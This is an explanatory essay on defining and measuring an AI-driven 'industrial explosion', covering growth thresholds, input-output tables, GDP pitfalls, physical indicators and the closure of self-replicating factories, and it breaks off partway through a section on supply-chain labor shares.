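# How to judge whether an industrial explosion is under way: factories and robots built by earlier automated factories

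## What an industrial explosion is, and the growth terms needed to discuss it

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production, in which automated factories and robots make most of the new factories and robots. Industrial capacity would then grow without needing more human workers. No economy has yet grown this way. Those who expect it think artificial intelligence (AI) will let machines take over both the physical and mental work of production. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that physical output could then double about once a year instead of every few decades. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, and some argue that the tasks machines cannot do will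 limit growth in the rest of the economy.

### Why extra machines need extra workers

Economists divide the inputs to production into capital and labor. Capital goods are things people make to produce other things. Examples include machine tools, robots, factories, chips for data centers, and power plants. Labor is human work, whether physical or mental.

If a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists bought ten more lathes, output would rise a little, since each machinist could keep a second lathe set up for a different part, but it would come nowhere near doubling. Roughly the same is true of a whole economy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put capital's share of all earnings at around a quarter. In a standard textbook model with that share, output is proportional to K^0.25 × L^0.75, where K is capital and L is labor. Doubling the machines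 with the same workforce multiplies output by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. Each doubling therefore adds about 19% to output but doubles the upkeep, so at some point building more machines stops being profitable. Binder says this is why people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

If robots and computers do the machinists' work, the workshop can double its output by buying ten lathes and ten robots. In the model, factories now make L as well as K, and doubling both doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours bases its explanation on this property in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, saying that people today can reinvest output in machines but not in workers, and that robotic workers would remove that limit.

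Fully automated factories can keep multiplying only if their owners reinvest enough of the output. Suppose a group of these factories has machines and buildings worth $100 million. Each year it produces $40 million worth of goods, after subtracting the materials and energy it uses, and $10 million worth of equipment wears out. If the owners put all $40 million into new equipment, they end the year with $130 million worth, and the larger group can grow by 30% again the next year. If they sell half the output to households, growth falls to 10%. If they sell three-quarters, growth stops. Binder expects competition between companies and between countries to make owners reinvest. This is a prediction about behavior, which is harder to check than one about machines.

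### Where the idea and the name come from

The mathematics used to study industrial explosions is much older than the term. John von Neumann's growth model, which appeared in English in 1945, describes an economy in which goods produce more goods, and gives the fastest steady rate at which it can grow. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson modeled an economy in which machines take over human jobs, and found that growth could become ten or more times faster. In 2021 another economist, William Nordhaus, tested economic statistics for signs that growth was heading for runaway acceleration, and most of his tests were negative. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026) applies von Neumann's method to American industry and arrives at a growth rate that Binder considers in line with Hanson's.

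The phrase "industrial explosion" is only a few years old. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of "an industrial and economic explosion" in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, and pictured self-replicating robot factories covering the Nevada desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse devoted a section of their March 2025 paper to the idea. Two months later, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) devoted a whole research note to it, *The Industrial Explosion*, which they described as rough. All four 2025 authors published through Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. Binder adopted the term in 2026.

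A skeptical article in Nautilus, a science magazine, asked what the robots would build Aschenbrenner's desert factories with, and whether more robots would have to mine and transport the materials. More robots would have to do that work, so the objection gives a fair idea of how much someone would have to automate. Davidson and Hadshar imagine an array of factories and machines, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, which can reproduce only as a group.

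MacAskill and Moorhouse define an industrial explosion by its speed, as "a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of society's industrial expansion". Davidson and Hadshar define it by its mechanism, a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Industrial growth can have one of these features and lack the other. A country could expand its industry very fast by hiring millions of farm workers, with no such feedback loop. A small automated plant could build copies of itself but take twenty years to do so, which would be too slow. From here on, "industrial explosion" means growth that has both the speed and the feedback loop.

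### How it differs from an intelligence explosion

The term "industrial explosion" echoes an older one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses that term for a rapid increase in AI capabilities that comes from AI systems designing and building more capable AI systems. An industrial explosion concerns physical production rather than thinking, so an AI system's proof of a new theorem, though good evidence of progress in reasoning, is poor evidence that anyone can run a foundry without staff.

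The two kinds of explosion overlap at one point, the making of computer chips. Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and running the robots that build chip factories and chips. Robots that build chip factories would contribute to both explosions. More chips and more electricity would allow more AI.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later, because mental tasks are easier to automate. Tasks in a field such as AI research vary less than those in physical industry. An AI can learn office work from the documents and screen recordings people leave behind, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. And software isn't affected by dirt, wear or misplaced parts.

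They also expect it to run more slowly, for two reasons. First, they think each doubling in robot technology takes perhaps one to four years, while AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. These ranges overlap, so the comparison is weak evidence. The stronger reason is that physical production takes longer. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it still needs years to manufacture millions of humanoid robots after perfecting the design. Building a complex factory also takes longer than the months needed to train an AI system.

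The case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, even though the industrial loop would start later. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, growth sustains itself until resources run short. Software growth may not sustain itself, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% for AI software on its own and about 80% for chip production on its own. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the reasons for this difference in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from January 2026.

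The harder part is reaching the point where the loop closes. Aschenbrenner accepts economists' standard objection that automating 80% of the work people did in 1800 caused no explosion in growth, because the remaining 20% became what everyone did and limited the total. He replies that he needs to automate only AI research, a small part of the economy. An industrial explosion can't avoid the objection this way, because it has to include mining, smelting, construction and transport. Binder argues that machines do not have to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, since factories can multiply without them. He also assumes no superhuman AI, so in his version an industrial explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion before it. In part 1 of his series, he concedes that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but says they are then making a technological claim that full automation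 will not happen.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a year. Doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double if that rate holds. Economists often use a continuous growth rate, which assumes growth compounds at every instant instead of once a year. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous rate. One of Binder's results is a continuous rate of 0.59, at which a quantity doubles in about 1.2 years and grows by about 80% in a year, not 59%.

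| Increase over one year | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | 1,024 |

Growth at any constant rate is exponential, so an economy that moves from 2% a year to a steady 30% is still growing exponentially, only faster. In faster-than-exponential growth, the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The growth rate stays constant if twice as many robots and factories produce exactly twice as much. If the larger stock also brings better designs or cheaper methods, output more than doubles and the next doubling comes sooner.

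Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. They had no reliable data for robots, so they borrowed the range from other industries; the figure for the economy as a whole is about three. If the first doubling takes two years and the growth rate doubles with every three doublings, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. Six doublings then take a little over seven years, instead of the twelve they would take at a constant growth rate. If this continued indefinitely, output would become infinite before the tenth year, so some physical limit has to stop the acceleration.

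Growth in a national total can also speed up because a fast-growing sector becomes a larger share of it. Suppose an ordinary economy of size 100 grows 2% a year, and an automated sector of size 1 beside it doubles every year. Total growth is 3% in the first year, 24% in the sixth and 81% in the tenth, when the automated sector makes up most of the total. Neither part's own growth rate has changed. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* (2026) begins with a model of this kind, in which investors feed a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. An observer who sees only the total could easily mistake the change in its makeup for accelerating technology.

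### How to read an input-output table

To work out how fast machines could reproduce, an analyst must know what it takes to make them, including the steel, the electricity and the machines that made the steel. This information is in input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables covering 402 industries.

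The table below has only two industries, and its numbers, in millions of dollars a year, are invented.

| Seller or recipient | Materials industry pays | Machinery industry pays | Final buyers pay | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials industry | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Machinery industry | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Workers (wages) | 40 | 35 | | |
| Owners of capital | 30 | 15 | | |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 120 | |

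Each industry's column shows what it spends on inputs and what is left for the owners. To make $100 million worth of machinery, the machinery industry buys $30 million of materials and $20 million of machinery and pays $35 million in wages, which leaves $15 million for the owners. Each industry's row shows where its sales go. Final buyers are households, governments and firms that buy new equipment to keep.

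The recipes can also be used to calculate costs further up the supply chain. Suppose a final buyer wants one more dollar's worth of machinery, which requires M dollars of extra output from the machinery industry and S dollars from the materials industry. Then M = 1 + 0.10S + 0.20M and S = 0.20S + 0.30M, which gives M = 1.31 and S = 0.49. Wages are 35 cents per dollar of M and 40 cents per dollar of S, or about 66 cents in all. Labor seems to make up about a third of costs when the machinery industry is considered by itself, but it makes up about two-thirds across the whole supply chain. A robot factory with no staff may therefore still depend on a great deal of human work elsewhere.

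Calculating growth also requires figures for the equipment and buildings each industry needs. If the materials industry needs $2 of machinery for every dollar of yearly output and the machinery industry needs $1, then raising each industry's yearly output by $10 million takes $30 million of new machinery. That machinery has to come out of the $70 million that now goes to final buyers. Binder's calculations center on dividing each industry's output between final buyers and expansion in this way.

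Real input-output tables describe production as firms organized it around human workers, and a fully automated industry would probably use a different mix of inputs. The tables are also out of date. In August 2026 the latest detailed American tables still described 2017, and an industry that doubled every year would grow about 500-fold in those nine years. The tables can help an analyst work out what growth to expect, but judging whether an industrial explosion has begun requires more recent figures.

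### The questions a judge has to answer

Anyone who picks a threshold after seeing the growth figures can set it so that almost any boom counts as an industrial explosion, or so that none does.

1. What has to grow, by how much and for how long, before the term applies?
2. How much of the work of making machines do machines already do, counted through the whole supply chain?
3. How fast should production grow at that level of automation if nothing gets in the way?
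4. Which tasks, materials or decisions could stall it?
5. What would the first years look like, while people still do much of the building?
6. Could ordinary automation, or a boom in one industry, produce the same figures?
7. Could a recovery from a slump, a wartime mobilization or a poorer country's adoption of existing methods produce them?
8. Do national statistics show a break from the earlier trend that is too large to put down to chance?
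9. If they do, did machines making machines cause it?

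## Deciding what must grow, by how much and for how long

The fullest public attempt to define an industrial explosion is *Industrial Explosion before 2040?*, a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. It will resolve as yes if its creator finds strong evidence, by January 1, 2040, that AI and robotics have caused an explosion in manufacturing capacity. One user wrote the question, about three people have bet on it, and the stakes are tiny, so the market's 60% probability is not useful evidence about the future. The wording is more useful, because it covers nearly everything a judge would have to specify and we can learn from what it leaves out.

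The creator sets four conditions:

1. Real manufacturing output per person rises roughly three- to ten-fold within about ten years, in the world or in at least one very large economic bloc. Growth is also faster and longer-lasting than in any earlier global industrialization.
2. AI systems and robots do most of the crucial work of building and running a large share of the new capacity, and factories clearly make robots and equipment that go into more such factories.
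3. Major analyses, for example by central banks or international institutions, attribute most of the growth to AI and robotics and not to a resource windfall, reconstruction or a jump in population.
4. Serious sources describe the change as a new phase of industrialization, and economic historians largely agree.

The creator also excludes three cases. In the first, AI does most of the world's science and software work, but people still build and run the factories. In the second, manufacturing grows quickly, but no faster than in a postwar boom or in a poorer country that is catching up. In the third, a single sector, such as chips, batteries or construction, surges without the rest of industry following.

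These exclusions are important because condition 1 compares a bloc's growth with earlier *global* industrializations, and the world as a whole has always grown more slowly than its fastest-growing countries. A large country catching up quickly could therefore outpace every global episode on record, and only the exclusions would prevent it from being counted as an industrial explosion.

The range from three to ten is also a weakness, because if output rose five-fold, people who had predicted an explosion and people who had predicted a strong boom could both say they were right. Condition 2 is similarly imprecise in its use of "large share", "most" and "crucial", and it covers only the new plants, not the mines and foundries that supply them. Conditions 3 and 4 depend on what experts write, which could take years. The creator promises to judge the overall picture without insisting on every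 detail. Some flexibility is sensible for an event nobody has seen, but it leaves the outcome to one person's judgment.

Another Manifold question, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, goes to the opposite extreme and depends almost entirely on one number. The answer is yes if, in at least one year before 2035, inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level, according to the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or a similarly credible body. Two people with the same figures would nearly always reach the same answer. But the question is not about factories, so a boom in software and services could produce a yes. Factories could also multiply without producing one, because of how statisticians calculate output.

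### How fast is fast enough

Thresholds are easier to compare when they are all expressed as annual growth rates. If output reaches m times its starting level after n years, it has grown by m^(1/n) − 1 a year. A three-fold rise in ten years is therefore 3^0.1 − 1, or 11.6% a year, and a ten-fold rise over the same period is 25.9% a year.

The best-known threshold is 30% a year, which Davidson (2021) used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* to define "explosive growth" in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That is about ten times the recent rate of about 3%. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu also settled on ten times the rate of the past century, and added that it must last at least a decade. Clancy arrived at 20% because he started from growth in output per person, which has been about 2% a year, rather than growth in total output.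 After ten years, an economy growing at 30% a year would be more than twice as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 20%.

| Threshold or comparison | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's average, 1979–2018 | 9.5% | 7.6 years | 2.5 |
| Manifold, lower end | 11.6% | 6.3 years | 3 |
| Clancy and Besiroglu | 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
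| Manifold, upper end | 25.9% | 3.0 years | 10 |
| Davidson | 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| Binder, one result with all output reinvested | 80% | 1.2 years | 365 |

The lower Manifold figure is too low. It is only two percentage points above what China averaged for almost forty years, and Besiroglu points out that several East Asian economies have had double-digit growth while catching up. Those figures are for whole economies, and manufacturing usually grows faster than the rest of an industrializing economy. With a threshold of 11.6% for manufacturing, ordinary industrialization could therefore qualify as an explosion. Using output per person does not help much, because a country can move millions of people from farms to factories without its population growing.

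A threshold of 25% or 30% is far above that record, but people who predict an industrial explosion are predicting something unprecedented, so a threshold that past economies had met would not test their claim. One objection is that such growth is so far outside experience that the threshold will never be met. Davidson replies to a similar objection that growth in world output first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, and that each rate was unprecedented at the time.

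A shared threshold also makes disagreements clearer. Besiroglu gives a 65% chance that growth would become explosive once AI can do the vast majority of human work, and Clancy gives 10% to 20%. Since they use the same definition, they must disagree about how the economy works.

A growth threshold also needs a starting point that excludes recovery from a slump. If a disaster cuts output from 100 to 60 and it recovers to 80 the next year, output has grown by 33% but is still a fifth below where it was. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) avoids this problem by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. The one-year Manifold question has the same rule. One commenter there put world growth in 2021, the year after the pandemic slump, at 9%, and another replied that it was about 2.6% measured from the earlier peak.

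How long the growth must last is harder to settle. One year is too short, because a few large plants opening together or a revision to the statistics could make growth look striking. But someone who has to decide whether an industrial explosion has begun can't wait ten years. If industry doubled every 1.2 years, as in one of Binder's results, it would by then be more than 300 times its original size.

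A better rule fixes the multiple and sets a maximum time to reach it, as the Manifold question does. Output takes ten years to triple if it grows 11.6% a year, a little over four at 30% and less than two at 80%, so a faster explosion would qualify sooner. If the maximum is five years instead of ten, tripling requires growth of at least 24.6% a year, far above any catch-up rate in the table.

### Defining it by speed, by cause or by acceleration

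All of these thresholds define an explosion by its speed. Statisticians can measure speed, but a growth figure doesn't show who or what did the building.

A definition by cause, such as Davidson and Hadshar's, fills that gap, but machinists have used machine tools to make parts for other machine tools for about two centuries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about technology in general. It says that a feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes its input tomorrow, and that most technologies arguably have one. A definition by cause therefore needs to set a minimum amount of feedback, such as machines doing *most* of the work of making new machines.

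The third option is acceleration, a growth rate that keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for AI research, but the same mathematics applies to factories. Suppose a group of automated factories has 100 robots and builds 30 more in a year. Its growth is accelerating if it builds more than 60 a year once it has 200.

| Robots built per year with 200 | Growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
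| 42 | 21% | Growth slows as the stock gets larger |
| 60 | 30% | Growth stays constant (exponential) |
| 85 | 42% | Growth accelerates |

Yearly construction is proportional to the stock raised to some power, which economists call an elasticity. It is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the three rows. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" when the elasticity is above 1 and the growth rate would rise even with no increase in outside inputs such as human labor. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

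Neither infinite output nor self-sustaining acceleration is a good definition of an industrial explosion. Nobody will observe infinite output. Requiring self-sustaining acceleration would exclude the economy in Binder's main calculation, which holds technology fixed. There, twice as many factories build exactly twice as many factories (an elasticity of 1), so production doubles every year or so but its growth rate doesn't keep rising. Excluding such an economy would miss most of what people are worried or hopeful about. Acceleration can also be too weak a test, since growth that rises from 1% to 2% to 3% would pass it. And it can be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end when some part of the process that AI has not improved begins to limit the rest.

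Still, acceleration is measurable and worth recording separately. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI growth would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising. For factories, an equivalent test could be whether the growth rate of automated capacity rises as that capacity gets larger.

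Acceleration also describes how abruptly a change arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) discusses a forecasting question on whether world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. If it does, there would be a period of growth at about 19% a year before growth reached 100%, which would give some warning. The answer would be useful, but it cannot help anyone decide whether growth is explosive, because both paths end in explosive growth.

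Speed and cause together still make the best test, because speed alone would admit wartime mobilizations and catch-up growth.

### Why GDP can give the wrong answer

Most of the thresholds above apply to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use, or to its worldwide equivalent. Statisticians compare years using real GDP, which removes the effect of changing prices. Binder declines to convert his results into GDP. He argues that an industrial explosion would upend the prices the conversion depends on, because goods become exponentially cheaper when machines make everything, including more machines. He adds that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on its price in dollars.

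An imaginary economy that produces only machines and haircuts shows how much the prices matter. Over ten years, machines become plentiful and cheap while haircuts become expensive.

| | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Machines produced | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price of a machine | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Haircuts | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| Price of a haircut | $20 | $40 |

At the first year's prices, output rises from $2 million to $11.1 million, which is 5.6-fold, or about 19% a year. At the last year's prices, the same quantities of machines and haircuts give a rise from $2.1 million to $3.2 million, which is 1.5-fold, or about 4% a year.

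Statistical agencies in many countries avoid choosing a single base year by updating prices every year and linking the results. If prices and quantities in the example change smoothly, this method gives growth of about 10% a year, similar to a good decade of catch-up growth, even though machine production grows by 26% a year.

The reason is that real growth, in the linked figure, is the average of the growth rates of all goods, with each good weighted by its share of spending (Trammell, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, 2026). In the example, machines fall from half of all spending to less than a third because they have become so cheap. Measured growth therefore falls from about 13% a year to about 9%, even though machine production never slows. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the historical example of American farming, which became so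 productive that it shrank to less than 1% of GDP.

New products complicate this further. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet. Performances grow by only 1% a year but gradually take over spending, so GDP growth falls toward 1%. People still have as much food as they would have had anyway, and they have music too. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. *What do GDP growth curves really mean?* adds that the order of events can change measured GDP. A life-extending pill adds a great deal to GDP if it starts out expensive and gradually gets cheaper, but little if it is very cheap from the start. In the second case, GDP might even fall as the rest of health care collapses.

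There is a good argument, however, that GDP is less misleading at the beginning of an industrial explosion than after prices have collapsed. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to *rise* in the first years, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Capital goods would then take a growing share of spending, so GDP would give their growth more weight. That share could stay high if owners kept reinvesting most of what they produced. A large, sustained jump in GDP would therefore still be important evidence of an industrial explosion, though the absence of a jump would be much weaker evidence against one.

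"Real manufacturing output", the first measure the Manifold question mentions, excludes haircuts but still has GDP's problem, because manufacturing statistics also combine different goods by price and adjust for quality. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, gives the example of computers. Between 2005 and 2018, the American price of a computer with fixed characteristics fell by three-quarters, so a family that spent the same amount in both years counts as having bought four times as much computer in 2018. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) warns that errors in such price indexes carry directly into measured output. It cites an index by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in which the quality-adjusted price of AI models fell by about 80% in less than two years. If spending stayed the same, that would count as five times the output.

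According to the newsletter Import AI, conventional statistics show the American AI sector growing slowly in dollar terms, while its computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year. After adjustment for better algorithms, its output grew by about 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or roughly 24-fold each year. Algorithms can become more efficient without anyone building a factory, so if statisticians adjusted the output of robots in the same way, a software update could look like an industrial explosion.

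### Energy, steel, machine tools and robots

Counting things in physical units avoids prices but requires choosing which things to count. In the long run the choice would hardly matter, because the fastest-growing economy in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* expands every industry at the same rate. The choice matters during the changeover, which is also when people most need to judge whether an explosion is under way. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* describes how industries then grow at different rates, depending on how much capacity they already have and how much the growing economy needs from them.

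Electricity is the most convenient measure because utilities meter it, a kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere, and every factory uses it. Energy use and industry should also eventually grow together if Davidson and Hadshar are right that energy, not raw materials, will set the final limit on the number of robots. A twentieth of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 100 trillion humanoid robots if each used as much power as a human body.

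At first, electricity generation could lag far behind robot production. Binder calculates that generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital. Over the same few years, robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions. Electricity would grow by about 19% a year for the first four years, below most of the thresholds in the table. Electricity use can also overstate industrial growth, because it rises when drivers switch to electric cars or companies fill data centers with chips, whether or not the chips ever control a robot. Total energy use does not keep a fixed relation to output either. In the early Industrial Revolution in England, it grew faster than output because the first steam engines wasted so much fuel.

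Steel has a long statistical record, and a ton of it is easy to compare across decades. But much of it goes into buildings, so a housing boom can raise steel output as much as new factories can. Steel output would also tend to exaggerate growth while the economy shifts toward metals and machinery, which make up a much larger share of the fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculation than of today's. Other metals can mislead because manufacturers can substitute one for another. Aluminum wires carry the same current as copper ones at half the weight, and motors wound with aluminum are only about 1.3 times larger. If copper became scarce and manufacturers switched to aluminum, copper production could stay flat while industry grew many times over.

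Machine tools come closest to the idea of machines making machines, because factories use them to shape the parts of robots, engines and other machine tools. Binder expects them to be in short supply at the start, so their output might be an early sign of an industrial explosion. But a count of machine tools can understate progress, because one modern machining center does the work of several older lathes, and a country could make far more parts with fewer machines. Orders also swing widely with the business cycle, so a strong recovery can easily look like a new trend.

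Robot counts are probably the worst measure to use alone. Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. That growth rate, about 12% a year, is above the lower Manifold threshold, even though machines were not yet doing most of the work of making robots. New types of robot start from such small numbers that they can grow a hundredfold and still be too few to matter. It is also unclear what to count. Binder expects self-driving excavators, cranes and robotic arms of all sizes, with tools mounted directly on the arms. Counting everything with a motor and a chip would include vacuum cleaners, but counting only humanoids would miss most of the machines Binder expects.

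### A definition to judge by

Each of these measures fails in a different way, so a judge is better off with several. A workable definition would say that an industrial explosion has begun when all of the following are true of the world, or of a region that makes at least a tenth of the world's manufactured goods:

- For at least half the items on a fixed list of capital goods and materials, yearly output in physical units is at least three times its highest level in any year up to five years earlier.
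- Electricity generation has at least doubled by the same test.
- Automated factories and robots did most of the work of making the new capacity, counted through the whole supply chain.

The list might include machine tools, industrial robots, electric motors, transformers, construction machinery, steel and aluminum. Because half of them must triple, a surge in robots alone would not be enough, and a decline in one material would not prevent a yes. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. The electricity condition is meant to exclude a boom in a few light industries. Its threshold is lower than the others because Binder's calculations suggest that electricity would take slightly more than five years to triple even in a real explosion. A country catching up quickly might meet that condition, but it would find the first condition much harder to meet.

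The exact numbers are debatable. A region could be smaller or the list longer, and someone who expects slower growth could reasonably allow seven years. A lower threshold would give an earlier answer but cause more false alarms. A government that could not wait for output to triple might act once it had doubled within three years, which is nearly the same pace.

The judge should publish the numbers in advance, whatever they are, along with the sources for each series and a rule for replacing any series that stops. Details that seem minor can decide a close case. If the definition of an industrial robot changes halfway through the period, or a country stops reporting its steel output, someone has to choose what to do, and by then they may know which choice gives the answer they want.

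## Measuring how far machines make the machines

The definition above requires automated factories and robots to do most of the work of making new capacity. Counting the robots in a factory doesn't show whether this is happening, because even a plant with no staff may depend on human work elsewhere. To find out, one has to trace the work back through the suppliers and measure how much of it people still do. Engineers ask what a group of machines can make, while economists ask who gets paid.

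### What a group of machines needs in order to copy itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team in Santa Clara, California, designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, 1982). A 100-ton "seed" would land with mining robots, paving robots, a chemical plant, a workshop for making parts, an assembly section, a computer and a roof of solar cells. It would then make 100 tons of its own components a year. Nobody has built the factory, but designing it forced the team to work out what a self-copying factory would have to make.

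The team used the term "closure" for the degree to which a set of machines can make everything needed to copy itself. One way to test for it is to list every part of the factory, down to the last screw, and check whether the factory could make each one. The factory must also process its own raw materials, generate enough energy in the right form, and control the whole operation. The team called these matter, energy and information closure. Finally, the factory must make enough of each part, fast enough. If it can make every kind of bearing, but only half as many as a copy needs, it will not produce a copy.

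Every machine needs other machines to make it, so the list of parts grows as those machines' parts are added. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, r new parts that are not yet on the list. The full list is then 1 + r + r² + … times as long as the original, so it doubles if r is 0.5 and never ends if r is 1 or more. The NASA team had good reason to think the list is finite, because most machines consist of the same kinds of shafts, motors and wiring, and one machine can make many kinds of parts.

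If human operators are allowed, a self-replicating system of machines already exists. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the factories of the United States, which as a group can clearly produce more factories. Only the whole network can copy itself, as in the array of machines that Davidson and Hadshar imagine, so looking for one robot that builds another is the wrong test.

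Starting with complicated parts can also make self-copying look simpler than it is. The NASA team imagined a robot that duplicated itself just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Real claims can have the same weakness. Freitas and Merkle note that robots at a Fanuc plant in Japan assemble robots of their own kind, but only "given parts". Judging a claim that robots are building robots therefore requires knowing what is delivered to the factory.

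Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit had the opposite combination, because the company made nearly every part itself but people ran the plant. Iron ore, coal and rubber came in from Ford's own mines and plantations, and the plant turned them into finished cars, which could not build another car plant. Freitas and Merkle would call a manufacturing system self-replicating if it makes all of its own structure, even if people control it. That standard is too weak for identifying an industrial explosion, because such a system still needs more workers to grow. Here, closure therefore means copying without human labor or outside parts.

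### Why the last few percent are hardest

The NASA team reviewed studies of manufacturing in space, which had concluded that a plant on the Moon could supply 90% to 96% of its own needs by mass. Engineers called the parts it would have to import "vitamin parts", after nutrients such as vitamin C that people need but their bodies can't make. Typical examples are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

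At 90% closure, each ton of vitamin parts from outside is enough for 10 tons of new factory. At 96% it is enough for 25 tons, and at 99% for 100 tons, so going from 96% to 99% quadruples the amount of factory that can be built with the same supply. But as long as the factory needs any vitamin parts, it cannot keep growing faster than their supply.

The parts a factory still has to import are usually the ones that take the most equipment to make. To make them, the designers have to add machines, and building and running those machines may require other things the factory can't make. Microchips are the clearest case, because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs perhaps 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. A lunar factory that made its own chips would have to copy all that equipment too, just to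 avoid importing a small quantity of chips.

The NASA team quantified the same problem for raw materials. It calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every chemical element it needed, under three assumptions about what the factory was made of.

| Assumed makeup of the factory | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of product, at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
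| Average American use of non-fuel materials, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Materials used by American industry, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil was enough for 90% closure. The last 10% took 10 to 1,000 times as much raw material as the first 90%. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90% or 95% and import the rest.

These figures depend on the Moon's geology. Rare elements are a smaller problem on Earth, where mines already extract them. Human work is probably the more important outside input here. People fix jammed machines, thread cables through frames and decide what to do when a shipment is wrong. As in the lunar case, a network that is 95% closed may be much less than 95% of the way to copying itself. Mass is also a poor measure of what is missing because it leaves out human work, and a factory can be held up waiting for a technician.

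### Following the money through the supply chain

Economists can calculate a good's network-adjusted capital share from records of what firms pay for, which is more practical than inspecting every factory. This share is the part of the good's price that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counted through the whole supply chain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes it among its indicators of an AI-driven transformation. The paper tracks the share for electronics manufacturing and for whichever industry has the highest one, and neither series was rising in July 2026.

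A hypothetical robot plant spends 10% of its sales on its own workers and 50% on components. The other 40% goes to the owners of its buildings and machines. The plant looks 90% free of labor if you count only its own workers. But the component makers spend 40% of their sales on workers and 20% on components from each other, leaving 40% for their owners.

For a robot that sells for $100, wages add up as follows:

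| Where the money goes | Components bought | Wages paid |
|---|---|---|
| Robot plant | $50 | $10 |
| Its component suppliers | $10 | $20 |
| Their component suppliers | $2 | $4 |
| The next suppliers back | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| All earlier suppliers | | $0.20 |
| Total | | $35 |

A shortcut is to solve for x, the labor share of components through the whole chain. Because a fifth of each component's price pays for other components, x = 0.4 + 0.2x, which gives x = 0.4/0.8, or 50%. The labor share of the robot is then 10% + 0.5 × 50%, or 35%, and its network-adjusted capital share is 65%.

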